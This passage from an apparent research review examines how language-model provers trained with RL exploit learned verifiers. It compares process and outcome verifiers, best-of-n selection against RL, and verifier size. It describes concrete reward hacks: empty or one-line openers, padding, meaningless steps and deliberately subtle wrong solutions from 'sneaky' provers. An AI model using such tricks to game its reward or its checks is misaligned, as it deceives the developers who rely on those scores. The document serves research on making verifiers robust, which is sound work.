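To find out why the exploits differed, Gadetsky and colleagues labeled the training solutions with the label-free verifier, then trained a third verifier on those labels with ordinary supervised training. The prover exploited this one too, but by writing its whole solution as one long step instead of giving empty replies. The team infers that the kind of exploit depends mainly on the pattern of labels in the training data and less on the training method.

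Neither selection nor error-finding tests would have predicted the difference in robustness. In a best-of-8 test on three mathematics benchmarks, the verifier with human labels averaged 60.0%, the label-free one 60.1%, and eight other process verifiers between 60.0% and 60.8%. On ProcessBench, the label-free verifier averaged about 48, compared with 57.5 for Cheng's verifier. Yet it resisted exploitation by the two mathematics provers for all 532 iterations, while Cheng's verifier failed at step 270. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different base models for their verifiers, but under the same RL recipe, a verifier that is worse at finding errors can evidently last longer.

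### Opposite failures in two verifier families

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter prover on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. In one run the reward was the Skywork verifier's score for the last step, and in the other it was the Qwen verifier's lowest step score. Both runs ended with high rewards and almost no correct answers, but the prover exploited the two verifiers in opposite ways.

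The prover trained against the Skywork verifier wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To measure how much of its reward came from style, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase its answers to unseen problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 for the original prover to 0.641 for the trained one, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The researchers attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style.

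The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so this does not show a gain in correctness. It may come from reasoning that looks advanced, such as ambitious intermediate claims, which rewording leaves intact. The share of the reward not justified by correctness is therefore larger than 43%.

Other tests by the same team help explain why the Qwen verifier gave full reward to a single opening sentence. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but not in the solution, the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 on average, while the Skywork verifier's fell by 0.45. When they inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, the scores fell by 0.78 and 0.15. The Qwen verifier was therefore good at catching contradictions. But when they removed the question, its score fell by only 0.07, because the solution no longer had anything to contradict.

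The team also searched directly for extra text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This text raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier's score from 0.24 to 0.95 and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork verifier's from 0.29 to 0.35, but never raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier's. A developer who ran only this test would have chosen the Qwen verifier as the most robust of the three, yet RL soon reached a perfect score on it. Added text can raise the minimum step score only by changing how the verifier scores later steps, whereas leaving out the weak steps raises it directly.

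These were single runs, and the verifiers differed in size and training as well as in their scoring rule, so the contrast can't be attributed to the rule alone. But Cheng's empty replies and Gadetsky's opening steps also came from runs that used the minimum, and Tiwari's one-sentence answer fits the same pattern.

### Fewer blind spots, or more places for them?

Step scoring removes some blind spots, because step labels mark bad reasoning as wrong even when the final answer is right. The labels also show where an error lies, and the selection experiments suggest that this usually makes the verifier somewhat better at judging complete solutions.

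The RL runs ended with answers that left the work out, repeated it or packed it into one step, and almost never with a subtle algebraic mistake that the verifier missed. A verifier that only checks each step for errors has no basis for rejecting an answer because a step is missing. In principle, an outcome verifier covers omissions, since an answer without a result is incorrect, but the opening braces that fooled Huang's small verifier show that it can fail there too.

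An omission is also an unusually easy exploit for RL to find. A mistake the verifier overlooks in one geometry problem earns reward there and perhaps on a few similar problems, but "Let's solve this step by step" earns reward on every problem, so every update reinforces it. This probably explains why some of these runs collapsed within 30 to 100 updates.

Scoring steps also adds parts to the reward that an outcome verifier doesn't need. Developers have to decide where one step ends and the next begins, how to combine the scores, and what baseline to subtract. RL exploited the combination rule in Cheng's first runs and the baseline in a later one, and the verifier could have judged the individual steps correctly in both cases. Mixing in some answer-key rewards helped Cheng's team, but it was not enough for the provers that Gadetsky's team trained against the verifier with human labels.

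None of these studies trained the same prover against an outcome verifier and a process verifier built from the same data, so it is unknown which would take longer to exploit under RL. The evidence moderately favours process verifiers for selecting among a fixed prover's outputs. It gives no reason to expect that scoring each step makes a verifier harder to exploit under RL, and step scores add components to the reward that the prover can exploit.

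## Does reinforcement learning exploit a verifier more than best-of-n selection?

Several process verifiers chose good solutions from a fixed prover's output, yet RL exploited them within a few hundred updates. RL therefore seems to be the harsher test, although when Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same preference reward models, overoptimization looked similar at equal proxy scores. The methods differ more clearly on exploits that the prover rarely produces. Best-of-n seldom returns one unless n is enormous, whereas RL can make it the prover's usual answer.

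### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Gao and colleagues optimized the same kind of prover against the same proxies with both RL and best-of-n selection. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n did to gain a given amount of gold reward, and also far more to lose it again.

Best-of-n stays close to the original prover. Its KL divergence from that prover grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.7 nats. Each RL update starts from the prover that the previous update produced, so changes can accumulate. Without a KL penalty, RL's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

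Much of RL's divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose training slightly changes a prover's wording, adding 0.03 nats of divergence per token. Over a 300-token solution, this adds up to 9 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 22,000 answers, even if the mathematics is unchanged.

An exploit can also become much more common with only a small divergence. Suppose it makes up one in a million of the prover's answers and training raises its share to 1%, leaving the other answers in the same proportions. The divergence is only 0.08 nats. Choosing the best of two answers produces a divergence of up to 0.19 nats, but it can at most double the exploit's share. Gao and colleagues mention both problems and conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

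Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between divergence and win rate than KL-regularized RL did. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the optimized prover's answer beats the original prover's. These results show that best-of-n diverges little more than necessary to reach a given win rate, but they don't show that it exploits the proxy less.

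### The comparison at equal proxy scores

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy score, which both methods try to raise, and the curves for RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. At first, RL had to raise the proxy score further than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so its proxy–gold gap was larger. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward.

Best-of-n was therefore the better choice for small proxy gains, while RL could achieve more in the end. The team doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that RL can teach the prover to write good answers it would almost never have produced otherwise, but no experiment in the paper tests this. The result also comes from preference models in a single setting, with mostly default PPO hyperparameters.

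The gap between proxy and gold reward also depends on how RL training is set up. When the team added a KL penalty, the prover reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, with no measurable improvement in gold reward. Two RL runs can therefore have the same gold reward but different proxy–gold gaps. The team warns that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The ceiling on best-of-n

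The average curves say little about very rare exploits, for which best-of-n has a mathematical limit. Let p be the probability that the original prover writes a particular answer y, and let F be the probability that a single answer scores no higher than y. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y when all n samples score at most as high as y, but not all of them score lower. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability, from which the limit follows:

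Pₙ(y) = Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

The inequality holds because the difference between the two powers equals p times a sum of n terms, none of them larger than 1. It also holds for a class of answers, such as every answer that contains a certain phrase, if p is the probability that a single sample belongs to the class. Best-of-n can return a member of the class only if at least one of the n samples belongs to it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is at most np.

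If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that best-of-n selects it stays under 0.04% at n = 400, where accuracy began to fall in Cobbe's experiment. Even at n = 60,000, that chance can't exceed 5.8%. If the exploit has a one-in-a-thousand chance per sample, the limit at n = 400 is 33%, which offers little protection.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this is not a fixed ceiling, because a developer can always increase n. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) works out when the protection disappears. It studies a system in which a learned filter removes unsafe answers and best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. If a fraction ε of the candidates are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability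 at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

The same calculation applies to a verifier's blind spot if the wrong answers in it outscore every correct one. Best-of-n then needs about 3/ε samples for a 95% chance of returning such an answer. If the exploit's probability ε is one in a thousand, that is 3,000 samples, and if it is one in a million, three million.

Quantilization, a related idea in the theory of rational agents, means choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction r of the options instead of taking the best one. No option can then become more than 1/r times as likely as it was before selection. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also warns that shrinking r can appear to improve performance while the risk rises, until the method suddenly fails. The same is true of increasing n in best-of-n selection.

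### Why RL has no such ceiling

Each RL update starts from a prover that earlier updates have already changed, so the increases multiply. Suppose each round of training makes the prover copy the output of best-of-8 perfectly. After one round, choosing the best of eight answers from the new prover is the same as choosing the best of 64 from the original. After seven rounds, the prover is equivalent to best-of-2,097,152.

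If the exploit starts as one in a million outputs and outscores everything else, its share of outputs is 0.4% after four rounds, 23% after six and 88% after seven, although no single round makes it more than eight times as likely. Real RL updates are usually smaller and less regular than this, but a training run may contain hundreds of them.

The calculation ignores that in RL, the verifier can't reward an exploit until the prover writes it. The prover in Huang's experiment wrote 8,192 answers per iteration. If RL didn't change an exploit's frequency, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about once in 122 iterations, and a one-in-a-billion exploit about once in 122,000. A rare exploit may also disappear before it spreads, as some of the rare trigger phrases did in Egashira's experiments.

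RL can sometimes reach a rare exploit by first reinforcing a weaker version of it. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained their model for explaining access decisions on a second reward that ignored irrelevant features. Over training, the average number of features the model cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The proxy reward reached 0.974, while faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Some of the model's early answers already contained more padding with irrelevant features than others, and the reward did not penalize it, so the model did not have to discover padding. A learned verifier that overlooks padding would allow the same gradual increase.

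Shared weights can also help reinforcement learning exploit the verifier. An update that makes one padded answer more likely will probably do the same for other padded answers, including longer ones the prover has not yet written. Best-of-n can return a weak version of an exploit, but this doesn't make the strong version more likely on the next question.

### Mistakes on one question and tricks that work on all of them

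Best-of-n searches each question separately, and nothing it finds carries over to other questions. RL changes one set of weights that the prover uses for every question, so the two methods are vulnerable to different blind spots in the verifier. The table compares two invented blind spots, assuming that an answer exploiting either one outscores all other answers. In the RL column, the prover writes eight answers to each of 1,024 training questions per iteration.

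| Blind spot | Best-of-400 | RL |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong answer for each question, with probability 1 in 1,000 | Returned for 33% of questions | Appears for about 8% of training questions in ten passes through the data, and earns reward only there |
| One phrase that works on every question, with probability 1 in 1,000,000 | Returned for 0.04% of questions | Appears about once in 122 iterations, and then earns reward everywhere |

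RL is less likely than best-of-n to exploit the first kind of blind spot, because learning a wrong answer that the verifier overrates on one training question is of little use on a new question. Best-of-n can find such an answer without any learning, by sampling many answers to the new question.

The most dramatic RL failures, such as the opening braces and the birthday greetings, were of the second kind.

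RL also changes the answers the verifier judges. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task in which a model, the prover, must produce a hidden sequence. They measured a trained verifier's accuracy on answers from the original prover and from a prover trained with RL against that verifier. Under some conditions, the verifier judged the RL-trained prover's answers poorly. Best-of-n also changes the mix of answers, but it returns only samples from the original prover.

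### A known dose and an unpredictable one

With best-of-n, the developer sets the amount of optimization by choosing n. The formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence before any answers are scored, and the developer can measure the success rate at many values of n on the same samples. If a large n turns out to be harmful, switching to a smaller one immediately undoes the damage.

The amount of optimization in RL depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the baseline and the answers the prover happens to sample, so the developer can't calculate it in advance. To undo the damage, the developer has to find out when it began and go back to an earlier version of the prover.

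To keep this control, best-of-n has to generate n answers to every question for as long as the system is in use. RL requires a compute-heavy training run, but the trained prover can then answer with a single sample. Best-of-n also doesn't train the prover, so if the prover never solves a problem, no value of n will help.

### Studies that used one verifier both ways

No published experiment seems to have optimized the same prover against the same learned verifier of correctness with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, then compared the success rates at equal verifier scores. A few studies come close.

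Cheng's and Gadetsky's teams each used their process verifiers for both selection and RL, and good results in selection did not predict how well a verifier held up in RL. Gadetsky's selection test was mild, since best-of-8 has a divergence of at most 1.2 nats. Both teams reported selection and training as separate tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference between selection and RL would remain at equal verifier scores.

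*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) used both search and RL on the same faulty verifiers. The search tried answers built from templates, and the RL trained a simple policy stored as a table of probabilities. Both found answers that earned high rewards but were mostly wrong. The experiment shows that both kinds of optimization can find such bugs. It doesn't show which would exploit a learned verifier sooner, because the verifiers were rule-based programs and the policy was not a language model.

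An older study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the contrast between selection and training. Earlier work had found that learned verifiers are good at choosing among solutions. Jiaxuan Gao (not the Leo Gao of the scaling laws) and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, adding a learned verifier's scores to a reward for correct final answers.

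| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| Correct final answer + outcome verifier | 30.6% |
| Correct final answer + process verifier | 11.2% after one epoch |

The outcome verifier neither helped nor hurt, according to the team because it only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly. The process verifier did serious damage because the prover learned to add meaningless steps. In one response, the step "Step ready." scored 0.12. A correct answer scored 5, about as much as 42 such steps, and the whole response scored 146.

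That result shows how badly RL can go wrong with a kind of verifier that is useful for selection. However, the reward in every run included the answer check, and the main experiments compare RL runs with each other. They don't measure how far best-of-n could have optimized against the same verifier before accuracy fell.

### Exponential reweighting as a stand-in for RL

Running RL many times is expensive, so some researchers use a mathematical substitute. Aouad and colleagues wanted to know whether their scaling law depended on the method of optimization. They compared best-of-n with exponential reweighting, also called exponential tilting, which makes each answer y more likely according to its proxy score r(y):

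π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the original prover, β sets the strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best possible prover for a common RL objective, the average score minus a penalty of KL/β. The reason is that, for any prover π,

average score − KL(π ‖ π₀)/β = (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*))/β

The right-hand side is largest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which means that π is the reweighted prover.

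Nobody can sample directly from this prover because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even one token would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Aouad's team instead sampled 8,192 answers to each prompt from the original prover and reweighted them. The peak gold reward grew with the amount of training data in the same way as under best-of-n. The team calls its reweighting method an idealized form of RL and leaves tests with actual policy training to future work.

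The substitute leaves out most of what makes RL dangerous. It only reweights answers that the original prover has already written, so it can't produce an exploit that isn't among them. A pool of 8,192 answers has a 0.8% chance of containing an exploit that the prover writes with probability one in a million. At maximum strength, the substitute picks the top-scoring answer in the pool, which is best-of-8,192. It also treats each prompt separately, so a trick that works on one prompt can't spread to others.

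Even when the exploit is in the pool, reweighting can give a different result from training. In the earlier invented example, a prover has three possible answers to a problem: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, reweighting multiplies the probabilities of both accepted answers by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Best-of-n also preserves the ratio if it picks at random among accepted answers, but RL without a KL penalty changes it. The table compares the methods at the point where the verifier accepts 98% of answers.

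| Correct / wrongly accepted at the start | Correct after reweighting or best-of-11 | Correct after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 20% / 10% | 65% | 90% |

All the methods have the same proxy reward, yet RL is much worse in the first case and much better in the second, because it amplifies whichever accepted answer is more common at the start. With a KL penalty and enough training, RL in this small example would end at the reweighted proportions, so the substitute describes the end point of penalized training under ideal conditions. Gao's RL runs mostly had no penalty, and developers usually stop training long before it converges.

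### Which method is safer at equal proxy gain?

For a small gain in the verifier's score, best-of-n is probably safer. It had the smaller proxy–gold gap early in Gao's curves, and it can't make a rare exploit common at the values of n most developers can run. This advantage shrinks as n approaches the inverse of the exploit's probability. At larger gains the evidence is mixed, because RL reached a higher peak gold score in Gao's experiments and could do better still with a verifier whose accepted answers are mostly correct.

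An experiment to settle this for verifiers would need a prover, a verifier and problems with an answer key that neither optimization method can use. Researchers would increase n into the thousands, train the same prover by RL several times with different random seeds, and plot the success rate against the average verifier score for both methods. It would also help to apply best-of-n to the RL-trained prover, because many systems might combine the methods this way, and an exploit that is still rare after training could be common enough for selection to find.

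## Does a larger verifier postpone exploitation?

Best-of-n selection and RL both exploit the verifier's errors, and a larger verifier should make fewer of them. In most experiments that compared sizes within one model family, provers took longer to exploit the larger verifier, or exploited it less. But enlarging a verifier usually makes it more accurate and always makes it larger relative to a given prover. Few experiments separate these changes. The ones that come closest suggest the verifier's accuracy matters more than its size relative to the prover, although some accurate verifiers have still failed early.

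### Proxy size and prover size in preference models

In their main size comparison, Gao and colleagues varied the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the prover and the training data the same. For best-of-n selection, both coefficients of the law changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For RL, a single value of α fitted every proxy, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

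Under the RL law, larger proxies therefore have a later onset and a higher peak. The table shows by how much, with invented coefficients where α = 1 and β falls by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in proxy size.

| Proxy parameters | β | KL divergence at onset (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 30 million | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
| 300 million | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
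| 3 billion | 0.35 | 41 | 2.24 |

The first tenfold increase in verifier size postpones the onset by about 4 nats and the last by about 21. There is good reason not to extrapolate this trend far, because if it continued, β would eventually reach zero and overoptimization would disappear.

Larger proxies generally also predicted the gold model's choices better, so the sweep doesn't show whether size itself matters. Gao and his co-authors hypothesized that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They plotted this loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 selection and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis. That test involved only about 5.9 nats of selection and no RL.

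They also kept the proxy fixed and enlarged the prover from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, once with a proxy of 12 million parameters and once with one of 3 billion. The larger prover started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both provers, and the proxy–gold gap was also almost the same, although the team had expected the larger prover to overoptimize much sooner. After the same number of RL steps, the larger prover had moved less from its starting point.

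Together, the two sweeps help separate the effect of a proxy's own size from that of its size relative to the prover. Making the prover five times larger hardly moved the onset, but enlarging the proxy did move it. This evidence comes from only two prover sizes, and a prover able to deceive the proxy on purpose might benefit from extra size where these two did not.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of prover sizes and found that larger provers gain less from RL. They trained their reward models on correctness labels for mathematics and code, so the models are verifiers on those tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter verifier, the average gain from RL on three reasoning benchmarks shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the prover grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

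They also varied the verifier while keeping the prover at 9 billion parameters. With PPO and four sampled answers per prompt, the prover averaged 52.3% on five benchmarks when trained with a 9-billion-parameter verifier and 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one, up from 50.7% before training. With sixteen answers per prompt, the difference between the verifiers shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. On most reasoning tasks the scores levelled off while the training reward kept rising. Since the scores did not clearly peak and fall, the experiment can't show whether the larger verifier would have postponed the onset of exploitation.

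### Verifiers trained against sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran the main experiment on the size of verifiers that judge correctness. They wanted a prover whose solutions a much weaker model could check. This requires a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, even from a prover that has learned to fool it. They used models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and measured each verifier's size as a fraction of the prover's pretraining compute.

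In each round, the team first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier with RL. The prover was a single model whose prompt told it whether to be helpful or sneaky. Both the verifier and the prover restarted from their initial weights in every round, so the rounds differed only in the verifier's training data.

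The reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average earned −1. Above the average, a helpful prover earned the margin for a correct solution and lost it for a wrong one. The signs were reversed for a sneaky prover, so it did best with a wrong solution that the verifier scored very highly. Because the reward uses the answer key, it directly trains the sneaky prover to find the verifier's blind spots. The number of RL steps the prover needs therefore measures how hard those blind spots are to find.

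When the verifier had one thousandth of the prover's compute, the sneaky prover needed more steps with each round before its solutions were mostly wrong but still convincing. Its errors also became subtler. In a round 3 solution about the cost of painting an apartment, the prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore budgeted for four gallons of paint instead of three, and the rest of the solution followed logically.

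The sneaky and helpful provers shared weights, which might have slowed the sneaky one. To rule this out, the team trained separate sneaky-only provers for up to 8,000 RL steps against verifiers of different sizes from five rounds. They tried three rewards: the original one, a stricter one that gave the verifier's score for wrong solutions and a fixed penalty for correct ones, and the verifier's score alone. Under the first two, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the solutions were wrong and scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Under the score-only reward, it counted as successful when accuracy fell below 20%.

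No attack succeeded after round 0 against verifiers with one hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until round 4 under both the original and the score-only reward. Attacks longer than 8,000 steps might have broken the larger verifiers too, and the team says its attacks are far from a complete test.

The method worked badly outside the middle range of sizes. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, repeatedly promised to introduce "useful concepts" and then answered 385 dollars, when the correct answer was 45. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

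Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen hyperparameters caused both failures. They tuned the most important one, the mix of solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data, only for verifiers with one thousandth of the prover's compute. They also suspect that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover may find it easier to simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The experiment can't properly test the second idea because the prover's size never changed, so the verifier's own size and its size relative to the prover always rose together, probably along with its accuracy.

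The team also tested the verifiers with a variant of best-of-n selection. Later helpful provers are right more often, so ordinary best-of-n would improve from round to round even if the verifier stayed the same. To remove this advantage, the team sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem and made each group of n half correct and half incorrect, so a random choice would be right half the time at every n. They left out problems without enough correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier's top choice was right more often in later rounds. Each round has its own prover, though, so some of this improvement may come from solutions that were easier to judge.

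### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

In another variant, Kirchner's team dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, as in most of the RL experiments above. In each round they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of that run to the next verifier's training data. They repeated this with verifiers ranging from one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same size as the prover.

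The collapse generally came later in later rounds, although it moved somewhat earlier for one verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Larger verifiers let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones also needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 steps. This agrees with Gao's curves, in which larger proxies have later and higher peaks. The gold reward here is actual correctness. Verifiers with about 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute improved the most over repeated rounds, while smaller ones and the equal-sized one improved less.

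Verifiers that survived this kind of training could still be vulnerable to other attacks. When the team attacked them with the two sneaky rewards, their robustness rose over the rounds in only some cases.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated part of Kirchner's experiment at a small scale, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and a 7-billion-parameter prover. Their prover rewrites an existing solution to make it easier to check. Its sneaky version has the right answer and must write a convincing argument for a wrong one. As in Kirchner's experiment, the sneaky version needed more steps in the second round than in the first. In a preliminary run with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the solutions became only slightly easier to follow. Kim and Lee ran two rounds and did not measure how long each size of verifier resisted exploitation.

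### Is it size, accuracy or the gap to the prover?

An experiment has to vary both the verifier and the prover to show whether the speed of exploitation depends on the verifier's ability or on its lead over the prover. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with provers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight prompted verifiers of 0.6 to 8 billion, in twelve combinations. The verifiers read a school mathematics problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and the reward was a calibrated version of their confidence that the answer was correct.

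Before training, Wang set each verifier's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction h then shows how far the verifier has moved from its initial false positive rate, FPR₀, towards accepting every wrong answer:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The table shows the results for the smaller prover, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training. AUC, also measured before training, is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

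| Verifier | AUC | Steps until h = 0.3 | h at steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

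Within each family, the prover fooled the larger verifier later and less completely. Similarly, the text that Tiwari and colleagues added to flawed solutions raised the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier far more than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. Size predicted exploitation much less well across families. The three verifiers of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 verifier behaved almost exactly like the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier, and their AUCs were similar (0.829 and 0.844).

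Across all twelve combinations, a higher AUC was correlated with a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. AUC was less strongly correlated with the speed of exploitation, and the interval for that correlation includes zero.

Wang also tested whether a verifier's lead over the prover determines how soon exploitation occurs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier has about six times as many parameters as the smaller prover, and the 7-billion-parameter one has about five times as many as the larger prover. The first combination also has the larger lead in skill, so if the lead determined the timing, its prover should have taken at least as long to reach h = 0.3. Instead, it did so about 2.6 times sooner, after 5 to 7 nats of KL divergence rather than 14 to 16. A second pair of combinations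 that Wang had chosen in advance showed the same pattern. With only twelve combinations, however, Wang can't formally separate the effect of the verifier's accuracy from that of its lead.

Prover size by itself made little difference. Both provers reached h = 0.3 after 45 to 50 steps against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier, and the larger prover took slightly longer than the smaller one against the 3-billion-parameter verifier. This fits Gao's finding and that of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose provers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to exploit the weak rubric verifier to about the same extent.

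In one combination, the verifier was smaller than the prover, with 0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion. The prover fooled it about as quickly as it fooled an equal-sized verifier, so the smaller verifier showed no sign of being more vulnerable. But the equal-sized verifier ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, which left little room for the smaller one to do worse. The smaller verifier also came from a newer model family and could solve about as many of the problems as the prover, so it is a poor example of a weaker verifier.

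Other evidence suggests that a stronger prover makes the verifier's job harder. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Wang's data show a milder effect. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier initially accepted 27% of the smaller prover's wrong answers and 36% of the larger prover's. A stronger prover can therefore start with a larger share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, without exploiting them any faster. It also makes fewer errors, and its correct answers compete with them for the reward. The RL tests cover a fairly narrow range of provers, so a much larger lead over the verifier might still matter.

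The most accurate verifier, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, delayed exploitation but was not much use as a reward. Even this verifier ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Under it, both provers had the same accuracy on held-out problems at step 150 as at the start, 33% and 61%. Wang doesn't describe these runs as overoptimization, because accuracy never clearly rose before it stalled or fell. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger prover gained about five points, while the smaller one made no clear gain.

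### Large or accurate verifiers that still failed

Among verifiers of the same size, the one more accurate on a fixed test set isn't always more robust. Huang and colleagues used two 1.5-billion-parameter judges, and the prover exploited the fine-tuned, more accurate one but never the other.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same mismatch in judges of creative writing. A judge compared two stories by the prover, and the update made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted for. The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first.

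At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than the bare-verdict judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the provers trained with the bare-verdict judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. With judges and provers of 4 billion parameters, the rating peaked at 961 under the bare-verdict judge. Under the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Some partly trained reasoning judges also trained provers better than their later, more accurate versions did.

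The team trained the two types of judge with different methods, so the difference may not come from the written reasoning. Creative writing also has no correct answers, and the gold model matched the Reddit votes only 79% of the time. Still, the experiment varied judge size separately from judge type. With the prover fixed at 4 billion parameters, training against larger bare-verdict judges produced better stories by the gold model's standard, even when the judge was already larger than the prover. The effect of size was less regular for the reasoning judges.

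A very large verifier can still have a blind spot that RL finds easily. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained a prover with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The prover ended up writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge consistently rewarded them. Even if a larger verifier had a tenth as many blind spots, it would offer little protection if one of them worked on every question, as these openers did.

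### What a small verifier learns to notice

Verifier size seems to matter less in best-of-n selection. Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the prover and the verifier separately on school mathematics problems, and a large prover with a small verifier solved many more problems than a small prover with a large verifier. This is partly because a large prover writes better candidates, and it doesn't show that a small verifier would be as hard to exploit as a large one.

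There is only weak evidence that smaller verifiers fail sooner as the number of samples grows. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy on 500 MATH problems with untrained Qwen3 models as verifiers. Between 64 and 128 samples, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.2% with the 0.6-billion-parameter verifier and rose from 76.2% to 79.0% with the 4-billion-parameter one. On a second benchmark, accuracy also fell with the smallest verifier and rose with the largest. These results are consistent with exploitation starting at fewer samples for smaller verifiers, but the one-point drop on MATH is a difference of only five problems.

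Cobbe and his co-authors found that small verifiers worked surprisingly well, and inferred that a verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one prover's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly. For instance, a prover's wrong solutions might tend to ramble or stop early, and a small model could learn to notice that without following the arithmetic. Such cues are enough to rank ordinary solutions from the same prover, but under RL the prover can learn to make wrong solutions look like good ones. A larger verifier has the capacity to check more of the mathematics, but if coarse cues already separate the solutions in its training data, training does little to teach it to do so.

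## Does more training data postpone exploitation?

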